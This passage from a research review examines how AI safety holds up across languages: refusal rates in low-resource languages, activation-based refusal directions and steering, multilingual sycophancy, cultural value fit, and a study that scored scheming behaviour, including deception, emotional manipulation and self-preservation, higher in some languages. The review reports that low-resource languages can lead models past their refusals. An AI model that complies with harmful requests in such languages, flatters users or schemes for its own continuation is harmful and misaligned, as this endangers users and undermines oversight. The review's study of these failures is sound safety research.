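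Results also varied among the African languages. When everything was in the local language, the models misjudged 24% of cases in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Swahili has the most resources of the four. But the Nyanja figure comes from only 39 cases and the Luganda figure from 74.

People who know the countries wrote the test's questions, which is an unusual strength. Language models wrote everything else, which is a weakness because violations in AI-written conversations may be easier to spot than real ones. That would help explain the nearly perfect English scores. A model that can recognise a broken rule in Zulu may also still break it when answering a Zulu speaker.

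### When English is the less safe language

English is not always the safest language for the leading commercial models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok families. They used 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and sampled ten answers to each request from every configuration. GPT-5.2 scored the resulting answers, about 1.9 million in total.

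In 22 of the 61 configurations, unsafe responses were most common in English. The difference was largest in Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For Grok configurations without a reasoning step, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

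The 22 configurations that showed the reversal come from perhaps six or seven models. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of only 16 models, running most models at four settings that control how random the answers are. The reversal appeared in all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which leaves little room for a large difference between languages.

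Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of requests and again found the reversal in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Compared with the first list, eight GPT configurations were new and eight Grok configurations had dropped out. The reversal therefore isn't limited to one dataset, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

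An unsafe answer in Swahili can have several causes. The model may be unsafe in general or particularly weak in Swahili, or the request may be hard to handle in any language. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is

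P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ, how robust the model is overall;
- δ, how much more or less robust it is in this language than in English;
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English;
- γ, how much harder the language makes every request;
- τ, how much harder the language makes this particular request;
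- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

For example, suppose a model with θ = 2 receives a request with β = 0 and α = 1. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request and another 0.5 to this one, the probability drops to σ(1), or 73%. If the model is also weaker in Swahili, with δ = −1, the probability drops to σ(0), or 50%.

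Different combinations of values in such a formula can fit the same answers. If every request is harder in Swahili, either a large γ or 315 separate values of τ could explain this. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in all ten languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other requests, they assumed that τ was small unless the data strongly indicated otherwise.

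The fitted model predicted unseen results fairly well. When the researchers withheld a whole language, it ranked a randomly chosen safe result above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, while predictions based on average rates by language did no better than chance. It did worse when they withheld a whole family of language models. In that test, looking up how other models had responded to the same request in the same language worked slightly better.

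The results support the idea that low-resource languages make some requests especially hard, in addition to making requests harder overall. In Javanese, 44% of the requests were harder than in English even after allowing for the overall effect of the language. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. These requests tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons more than abstract ones such as discrimination. The models' answers to the same request also varied more in low-resource languages, so a test that samples only one answer per request would be less reliable there.

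Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it produced some of the most extreme cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 of the 30 extreme cases they examined that had perfect translations. Because there were so few cases, Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible part of the explanation.

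### One main factor

Before fitting the formula, the researchers checked whether a single number could describe each model's safety. Several numbers would be needed if, for instance, one model were good at refusing requests about weapons but poor at refusing hate speech, and another had the opposite pattern.

The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying quantities that can account for a table of results. One factor accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the second. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. On the second dataset the ratio was 3.3, barely above the minimum of 3 the researchers had set, so the finding is less secure there.

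This could be good news for rare harms, because a model that refuses common ones may well refuse them too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each model uses a shared mechanism to refuse different harms. A comparison between models can't establish that, because companies that train carefully against weapons requests probably do the same for hate speech. The analysis also covered only standard categories of harm, which safety datasets probably include.

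### Did Grok understand the requests?

Grok's lower unsafe-response rate in Bengali could have been due to poor comprehension. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a small OpenAI model sort Grok's safe answers into real refusals and failures of comprehension. Only 2.2% were comprehension failures, and correcting for them changed the unsafe-response rate by less than one percentage point. The rate in English remained 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in each of the low-resource languages.

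The check covered only Grok, so the reversals in DeepSeek and Claude could still have other explanations. It also relied on a small model to judge answers in languages like Javanese. But the result is very different from that in Yoruba, where Qwen3-32B understood only 8% of requests. For large commercial models in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, low rates of unsafe responses now seem to come more from refusals than from failures to understand the request.

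Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal. The requests were originally in English, so they may work best in English, although the result held up on the second dataset, which used a different translation process. Companies may also balance helpfulness and caution differently. If a developer trains its model to be permissive in English, that permissiveness, like refusal, may carry over only partly to a language such as Bengali.

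The study can't show how scale affects safety, because most of the companies don't publish their models' sizes, and DeepSeek, which does, had only one model in the test. But newer models aren't always safer. At the same setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe responses 4.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. The older model's lower rate may partly reflect general caution, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful requests as harmless or mostly harmless.

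The same thing can happen in much newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, despite being more capable. The card's summary doesn't separate this result by language. The card also includes results on two multilingual exams, GMMLU and MILU, but these measure knowledge, not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

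### Yoruba, Pidgin and other West African languages

The study by Anyanwu and colleagues is smaller than the one by Zhang and colleagues, but native speakers scored the answers, and 228 of the 400 requests were new and about Nigerian life. Its results also show how the effect of comprehension on safety can reverse.

In Nigerian Pidgin, the models that understood more requests gave fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.76. In Yoruba, the correlation was weakly positive (0.25). This fits the earlier suggestion that models become dangerous in a language before they become safe in it, with Pidgin further along than Yoruba. But the pattern could easily be a coincidence, because it comes from only six models, which differ in many ways besides comprehension.

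Qwen3-32B is an exception to the Pidgin pattern. It understood 87% of the Pidgin requests but gave harmful answers to 28% of them, compared with 13% in English.

The weakness in Pidgin also depended on the kind of harm. On average, the models refused 52% of requests for dangerous instructions in both English and Pidgin. They did worst with requests for ethnic and cultural stereotypes, where 44% of the Pidgin answers were harmful. Refusals may carry over more easily for harms that look much the same everywhere than for those that depend on relations between Nigerian groups.

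Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reported a much larger failure in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. The order roughly matches how much text each language has online.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of language. Each language had only 14 requests, and the English ones were worded more directly than the others. Faruna also identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, so a polite refusal in Igala could have counted as compliance. In the other study, native speakers judged only 6% of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash's Yoruba answers harmful. The studies used different requests and measured different things, but that result makes it hard to believe that the newer model really complied with almost half of the requests.

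By contrast, the safety gap between English and six African languages halved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 in the comparison by Akinode and colleagues described earlier. New generations can therefore narrow the gap in one company's models and widen it in another's.

### Sycophancy

Unsafe behaviour also includes sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whatever they say. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* tested six open models in 38 languages and on 33 topics by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to two ready-made answers, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. The table shows how often the agreeing answer had the higher probability for each model. The table's last group consists of languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which are almost absent from the data developers use to train chatbots.

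| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, the largest model tested, is built for Indian languages. It did as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, as in the high-resource group, but it had the widest gap of all for languages left out of its training. The researchers' conclusion that language coverage matters is well supported. They also conclude that size doesn't matter, which is not well supported because they tested only one size from each model family and themselves expect that models with 70 billion parameters or more might do better.

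A simpler explanation for some of the worst figures may be that the models couldn't tell agreement from refusal in Khmer. A model that understood neither answer would pick the agreeing one about half the time, provided nothing else made one answer more probable, and several of the rates in the last column are close to 50%. This would be a serious failure, but a different one from a tendency to please the user. Random choice wouldn't explain the cases where models chose agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao.

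The gap between languages was about as wide for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. In Qwen2.5, for example, it was 19.8 points for topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 for topics such as entertainment. Any extra caution that safety training gives models about dangerous topics did not narrow the gap.

### Scheming

*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examined scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing other goals. One AI system held long conversations with Qwen3-30B-A3B to draw out bad behaviour, and another scored five behaviours, such as deception and emotional manipulation, from 1 to 10. The average score was about 2.1 in English and Chinese, about 2.6 in Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese, and about 3.2 in Vietnamese. The paper reports this as a 34% increase in lower-resource languages.

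Much of the increase comes from one behaviour, self-preservation, which scored 4.4 in Vietnamese and 3.4 in Spanish but the minimum of 1.0 in English, Chinese and Arabic. Without it, the increase is about 18%. The judge may also score conversations differently by language.

The study used a single model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size, despite the word "scales" in its title. It also didn't include a language as rare as Hausa. It is useful mainly because it suggests that differences between languages may also affect how a model behaves over a long conversation, where they would be harder to notice than a missing refusal.

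### What a clean test of size would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size in very rare languages. Shi and colleagues compared sizes within generations but left out low-resource languages. Abdullahi and colleagues included such languages but measured judgment, and their two Llama models came from different versions. The RefusEU experiments kept the safety data the same but compared only two model sizes.

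A clean test would use one family of models in at least five sizes across a wide range, all with the same pretraining text, tokenizer and safety training. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so researchers would have to hold the amount constant to isolate the effect of parameter count. They should also repeat the safety training several times at each size, because in the robustness experiments chance differences between training runs could outweigh the effect of doubling model size.

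It would help to train the whole series of models twice, once with safety data only in English and once with examples in every language tested. The English-only series would show whether refusals transfer better to other languages as models grow. Comparing the two series would show how much the examples in other languages help at each size.

The languages should range from English to ones like Hausa and Yoruba, and the researchers should know each one's share of the pretraining text. Some developers publish these shares. Truong and colleagues rejected those developers' models only because the models couldn't handle long enough conversations for the auditing tool. Short harmful requests wouldn't require long conversations, so researchers could apply identical safety training to several sizes of model from one of these families without paying for pretraining.

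Native speakers should write or check the requests, including harmless ones that resemble the harmful ones, and record whether each model understood them. Some requests should be hard enough that even the largest model fails on them in English, so that the gap between English and other languages can widen as well as shrink.

Finally, the test would have to be large. Measuring how a gap changes takes about twice as many requests as measuring the gap itself, because there are four uncertain rates instead of two. If the unsafe-response rates are around 20%, detecting a 5-point change in the gap from one model size to another with 80% probability takes about 2,000 requests per language for each model. Giving every model the same requests should reduce that number somewhat, because some of the chance variation comes from which requests are in the test.

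## Whether a model fails to recognise harm or fails to act on it

Tests of a model's answers show how often it complies with harmful requests in Hausa, but not why. Knowing why would help predict the effect of scale. If a model applies one general rule to refuse anything it recognises as harmful, a larger model that understands Hausa better should also refuse more harmful requests in Hausa. If a model learns to refuse each kind of request separately, it could understand a harmful Hausa request perfectly and still answer it. Researchers have begun to investigate this by examining what models compute before they answer.

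### Three ways to fail

Suppose someone asks a model in Hausa how to poison a neighbour, and the model doesn't refuse. It may have failed in one of three ways:

- *Comprehension*: the model doesn't understand the request, so it repeats the question or writes nonsense.
- *Recognition*: it understands the request but doesn't register the harm, perhaps because the person used a local euphemism.
- *Action*: it registers the harm but answers anyway.

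Models should misunderstand requests less often as they grow, because they learn languages in pretraining. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on practical tasks in 11 languages and found that larger models did better even in the weakest languages. But Hindi and Japanese were the weakest at every size, and the gap between languages didn't close.

Larger models should also get better at recognising harm, though perhaps more slowly, since they can learn from ordinary text what people consider harmful. They may not get better at acting on what they recognise, because pretraining doesn't teach a model to refuse.

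### Reading a model's activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at every layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token at each layer.

To find out how a model represents harm, researchers give it harmful and harmless requests and record the activations at the end of each one. They average the lists for each group and subtract:

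d = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can then score a new request by how far its activations lie along d. They commonly test the score by measuring how often a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that a direction of this kind can control refusal. When the researchers added it to a model's activations, the model refused even harmless requests. Many studies therefore call d a "refusal direction", although its calculation depends on whether requests are harmful, not on whether the model refused them.

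A model can recognise harm without refusing, because it represents the two separately. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a direction for each inside OpenAI's gpt-oss, with a similarity of only 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

### Harm that models register but don't refuse

Aziz and colleagues found far fewer refusals in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and looked for the cause inside their three small models. They calculated a harm direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in 13 others. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

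In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the worst results were far above chance. This included some languages where the models seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range where the models normally refuse.

Aziz and colleagues then strengthened refusal whenever a simple classifier classified a request as harmful based on the model's activations. They adjusted the classifier to each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The table shows refusal rates for harmful requests and, in the last column, the share of remaining failures in which the classifier failed to detect the harm.

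| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource, before | Low-resource, after | Remaining failures: harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 62.7% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 90.8% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 48.0% | 50% |

The average refusal rate for harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half of the gap to high-resource languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%, so the models hadn't simply become more cautious about everything. Their scores on a multilingual exam hardly changed.

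The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, nearly all of them occurred because the classifier missed the harm. In Qwen, the classifier usually caught the harm, but strengthening refusal wasn't enough to make the model refuse. It flagged 84% of the harmful requests in Amharic, yet Qwen still refused only 32% of them. Three models of about the same size therefore needed different remedies.

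The study's title calls these failures of action, "not representation", but Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of them. A classifier can also find information in the activations that the model never uses. The automated judge, GPT-4o mini, misclassified compliance as refusal more often than the reverse, so the refusal rates are probably somewhat too high both before and after the intervention.

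### A more pessimistic result from African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation but doubted that models have a shared idea of harm. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including one adapted to African languages, on harmful questions in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Twi (spoken in Ghana). Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then rewrote them with local phrasing and context.

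They calculated d separately in English and in each African language, then measured how much of the English difference the other language retained:

retained share = (d_language · d_English) / (d_English · d_English).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A share of 100% means that harm shifts the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative share means a shift the opposite way. The table gives the results for the corrected translations at one middle layer.

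| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10%. Rewriting the questions with local phrasing changed the shares by at most about three percentage points. The models gave standard refusal phrases an average probability of only about 1%, although they might sometimes have refused in other words or in the wrong language.

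Oppong and colleagues agree with Aziz and colleagues that the models represent harmful content but don't connect it reliably to refusal. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili. The researchers also found that d was almost the same for the translated and the localised questions, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. This is weak evidence that the models represent harm, because both sets of questions cover the same subjects in the same language, and both calculations subtract the same harmless questions. The results would be similar even if the models did not represent harm.

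Some of the failures probably happened because the models did not understand the prompts. Native speakers found that the models often repeated themselves or copied the prompt, especially in Twi, and sometimes wrote garbled Amharic.

### A weak signal or a separate one?

Aziz and colleagues found that the idea of harm a model learns in English or other common languages largely carries over to rare ones. Oppong and colleagues concluded instead that models mostly learn a separate idea of harm for each language.

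Part of this disagreement may come from the two papers measuring different things. Suppose harmful requests in English score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. In Hausa, the averages are 1 and 0, and scores in each group typically vary by about 0.3. By Oppong and colleagues' measure, Hausa retains only 10% of the English signal. By Aziz and colleagues' measure, recognition is nearly perfect, because a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one 99% of the time. The model would still refuse almost nothing in Hausa, because scores there stay far below 5.

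This can't explain the negative shares. In the August study, harmful Swahili requests to Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower than harmless ones, but Aziz and colleagues found above-chance recognition in every language. The studies used different requests and sometimes different layers, and Aziz and colleagues based their direction on ten languages instead of English alone. Measures of sharing between languages can also disagree about the same model. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found this for 21 models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, and suggest that it happens because activations tend to cluster in a narrow part of the space.

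The June study is better evidence about what a shared direction can do, because its researchers changed the activations and saw refusals increase. Oppong and colleagues only observed activations and acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

### Can models recognise harm when the wording doesn't give it away?

Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions, which usually differ from them in subject and wording as well as harmfulness. Balani and Panda (2026) made a similar comparison in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, where even a classifier that used only the length of each request scored 69%, better than chance.

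Balani and Panda therefore also used harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Request length then barely helped to tell the two apart. They trained a classifier on the activations for English requests and tested it in nine other languages. The table shows how often the classifier scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one in Qwen2.5-7B.

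| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 99.7% |
| Hindi | 100% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

Aya Expanse 8B gave similar results. In Amharic, both models did little better than guessing when the wording was similar. The apparent recognition of harm in rare languages may therefore be partly recognition of subject matter or style.

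A small translation model translated the test requests, and it could easily have lost the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. But translation quality doesn't fully explain the results, which were much worse in Telugu than in Vietnamese and Arabic despite similar translation scores. The researchers measured quality by translating the requests back into English with the same model, which could hide some errors. Recognition also tended to be worse in languages whose words are split into many tokens, but nine languages were too few to separate this from the amount of training text.

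Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, likewise paired harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones. They could barely detect a request's harmfulness from the later layers of three models when the request was in Yoruba or Zulu.

The June study found a low rate of over-refusal on ordinary harmless requests. The rate would probably be higher for Swahili speakers who ask innocent questions that sound dangerous, which matters for efforts to strengthen refusal.

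### How far refusal carries over between languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one refusal direction could work in many languages. They strengthened refusal in Gemma 2 9B using a direction calculated from English requests. Compliance with harmful requests fell to zero in most of the 14 languages tested, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions calculated from German or Thai worked about as well as the English one.

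These results show that a model can refuse requests in Yoruba, but not that it can distinguish harmful Yoruba requests from harmless ones, because adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker safety in other languages to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which is a failure of recognition.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers in Russia. Using the English direction to strengthen refusal in Qwen2.5-14B cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect in any language, including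 their own, because the model barely separated harmful from harmless requests in those two languages.

Refusal therefore seems to carry over to some languages more than others. Belarusian may benefit from its closeness to Russian. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly found that two models with 8 billion parameters were safer to begin with in languages that shared more internal safety pathways with high-resource languages.

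A model that handles several languages well may recognise harm similarly across them but still refuse harmful requests more often in some than in others. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, using harmful requests paired with similar harmless ones. In the middle of the network, the directions representing harm in English and five Indian languages had an average similarity of 0.90. The model produced the refusal in later layers, along a nearly unrelated direction.

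Those later layers also processed languages more separately. Most of Sarvam's layers have 128 parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. At a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language, but at the last layer, at most two were. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also found that languages shared more safety features in the middle layers than in the early ones, and that English shared few with other languages near the end.

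Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal at every step as Sarvam wrote its answers in the Indian languages. This turned 65% of its failures into refusals, while it refused only 4% of the harmless requests. They conclude that the gap between languages in this model is not a failure to detect harm. Their conclusion fits the June study better than the August one, but Sarvam had far more training in Hindi or Tamil than most models have in Twi.

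### One rule or many?

Some evidence suggests that models follow a general rule for refusing harm. Zhang and colleagues found that one main factor explained much of the difference between models across kinds of harm, and training that left out attacks on Native Americans still improved refusals of those attacks. But neither finding shows that a model has a single internal mechanism for refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several directions for different kinds of refusal, but strengthening any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal. The trigger for refusal may also vary between models. Of the four models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, two appeared to refuse in response to harm and one in response to moral content more broadly. The fourth model's trigger was unclear.

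These results are easiest to explain if models have a fairly general ability to refuse but connect it much more strongly to some situations than to others. A few examples might then be enough to strengthen a weak connection, which would help in languages with almost no safety data. The 64 examples per language in the June study made a large difference for Llama. Without them, the method made Llama refuse harmful requests less selectively than the unmodified model did. But even with the examples, Qwen complied with most harmful requests in Amharic, so some rare cases probably need more training.

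### What is known about size

No study described here measures both recognition and refusal in rare languages across several sizes of the same model. The June and August studies, and the one by Balani and Panda, used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested models of several sizes to check that their result was general, but didn't report how it changed with size.

The closest test of recognition is in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers found internal features that responded to toxic English text and used them to detect toxic text in 12 other languages. The features transferred to other languages better in the larger model, although toxic text in Amharic remained hard to detect. This supports the prediction that recognition improves with size, but the study didn't test refusals.

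*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models fail to act on harm. Faruna strengthened refusal in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The share of harmful requests refused rose by 80 to 82 percentage points in the smaller model and by 96 to 100 in the larger one. The smaller model also refused nearly every harmless request. Faruna didn't measure this for the larger model, which may have been just as indiscriminate.

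The kind of refusal seemed to change with size. In a manual check of 128 answers, most apparent refusals by the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only expressed uncertainty about the language, while the 70-billion-parameter model mostly identified the harm. This suggests that the larger model misunderstood less often, although the two Llama models come from different versions and only one person judged the answers.

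There is less evidence that size fixed failures to act on recognised harm. The 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rates in Yoruba and Igala rose by 100 points, so it must have refused almost nothing beforehand. The smaller model started at 14% and 16%, but some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, its refusal rate in Igbo reportedly started at 30% and rose by 80 points, which would take it above 100%. The larger model's result is more believable because Anyanwu and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B refused no harmful requests in Yoruba, even though it understood nearly a third of them.

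## Less-documented cultures and unusual moral dilemmas

Many questions about culture and morality have no single right answer. People in Denmark and Nigeria may disagree about what adult children owe their parents, and people within each country disagree too. Researchers therefore usually measure how closely a model's answers agree with those of some population. A test of refusals can instead use the same right answer in every language, because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to poison a neighbour.

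### How researchers score agreement

Many studies use human answers from the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples in dozens of countries about family, religion, politics and work. Researchers can compare the share of people who support each position with the share of a model's answers that support it.

The choice of score can also affect how closely a model appears to match a country's views. Suppose 80% of a country's people support environmental protection, 55% support easier divorce and 30% support higher taxes. A model whose answers favour these positions 52%, 50% and 48% of the time gets a perfect rank correlation, because it puts them in the right order. But its answers are much more evenly split than public opinion on the environment and taxes, and a score based on the distance between the two sets of percentages would penalise that.

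A model's answers can also match a country's survey results by accident. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) found that most correlations between countries' survey results were between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that answered every question like an average American would therefore seem to fit many other countries fairly well.

A model that matches a culture's average opinion may not reflect the range of opinion within it. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a trade-off between matching a culture and preserving its diversity of views. For example, a chatbot that always gives Nigerian users the majority view may score well but still serve the minority badly.

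The majority in a survey may also be wrong, and the people affected by an answer may want something different from what the majority says about them. If most respondents are prejudiced against a small group, a model that shares the prejudice will score better than one that doesn't.

### Does better language ability bring better cultural fit?

Rystrøm and colleagues tested three Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, to imagine surveying several random people on a topic and write down the responses. The prompts didn't name a country, so the language was the only clue to the culture.

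In the Gemma family, models with better language skills fitted the local culture better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, better language skills were associated with a better fit in English and a worse fit in Dutch, and had no significant association with fit in Danish or Portuguese.

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help only up to a point, after which other parts of training matter more. That would explain why better language ability helped the weaker Gemma models but mostly didn't help the OpenAI models. But three models per family are too few to locate such a threshold, and the OpenAI models differ in much more than size.

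How consistently a model answered predicted its cultural fit better than its language ability did. All the models gave less stable answers than people do, and noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying opinions match. A standard formula from psychology shows by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(model's consistency × people's consistency).

Suppose a model matches a country's opinions perfectly, and people's consistency is 0.75, within the range Rystrøm and colleagues found. If the model's consistency is 0.25, the observed correlation will be only 0.43. If a newer model raises its consistency to 0.5, the correlation will rise to 0.61, even though its opinions are the same. The highest correlations in the study were about 0.4, so noise could account for much of the shortfall. The researchers allowed for consistency, so steadier answers alone don't explain Gemma's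 improvement.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) found that larger models generally showed stronger consensus in their answers when the test covered several cultures, while two of the smallest often had the weakest structure. Consensus among a model's answers is useful, but a model can be consistently wrong about a culture.

Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether models leaned towards American values. Five of the six did so in Dutch and three in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. In Dutch, the lean weakened as the Gemma models grew. These languages all belong to well-documented cultures, so the results don't show what happens with less-documented ones.

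### Size, web text and national income

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, covered a wider range of countries. They told ten models to answer a 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The survey measures six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The models' answers varied much less between countries than real people's did, and stayed near the middle of most scales.

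A country whose real values are near the middle would therefore seem to fit well whatever the models knew about it. To correct for this, the researchers divided one average distance by another:

deviation ratio = distance from the country's real scores to the global average ÷ distance from the model's scores to the country's real scores.

A higher ratio means a better fit. The United States had the highest ratio at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Bangladesh had the lowest at 0.59.

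Under the formula, a model that ignored the country's name and always gave the global average would score exactly 1, a baseline the paper doesn't discuss. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, including China, Egypt, Indonesia and Tanzania. So for most countries, the models' estimates of an average citizen were less accurate than assuming that the country matched the global average.

Larger models tended to fit better, in what the researchers call a "somewhat log-linear" relationship, but the best of the ten models was GLM-4, the second smallest at 9 billion parameters. The comparison used each model's average over all 20 countries, so it can't show whether the gap between the United States and Bangladesh shrinks as models get larger.

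Sukiennik and colleagues describe cultural fit as having "very strong" correlations with a country's web content and its GDP. Such correlations would be expected if models learn about a culture from the amount of text about it. But the United States is so far ahead on all three measures that it alone could produce much of the correlation. The researchers also used total GDP instead of income per person, and estimated web content from each country's main language. Brazil's web pages therefore count towards Portugal's total, yet Portugal came second to last in cultural fit. More text in a country's language evidently doesn't help much if most of it comes from elsewhere.

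Telling a model which culture to adopt helps, though unevenly. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), doing so brought seven of eight models closer overall to the six countries tested. The United States still had the best fit, and the fit for one country became about 14% worse. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better prompts. The average fit improved, but the method still failed for some countries.

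### A larger model that did better in Arabic and worse in Bengali

Cultural knowledge also affects practical tasks such as recognising abuse, because a phrase may be offensive in one country and harmless in another. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a small and a large Llama model on two such tasks in Arabic and two in Bengali. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the models without extra training.

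| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic hate speech | 23.2 | 53.3 |
| Arabic offensive language | 38.7 | 76.9 |
| Bengali racism | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Bengali threats | 45.7 | 30.7 |

On average, the larger model scored 34 points higher in Arabic and 15 points lower in Bengali. The researchers conclude that scaling a model does not necessarily make it more culturally aware.

The difference in Arabic seems to come partly from how the models handled the instructions. A longer prompt that asked the model to reason about the culture raised the small model's Arabic average from 31 to 56 but the large model's only from 65 to 67, which cut the large model's lead from 34 points to 11. The same prompt made the large model much worse in Bengali, where its score for detecting threats fell to zero.

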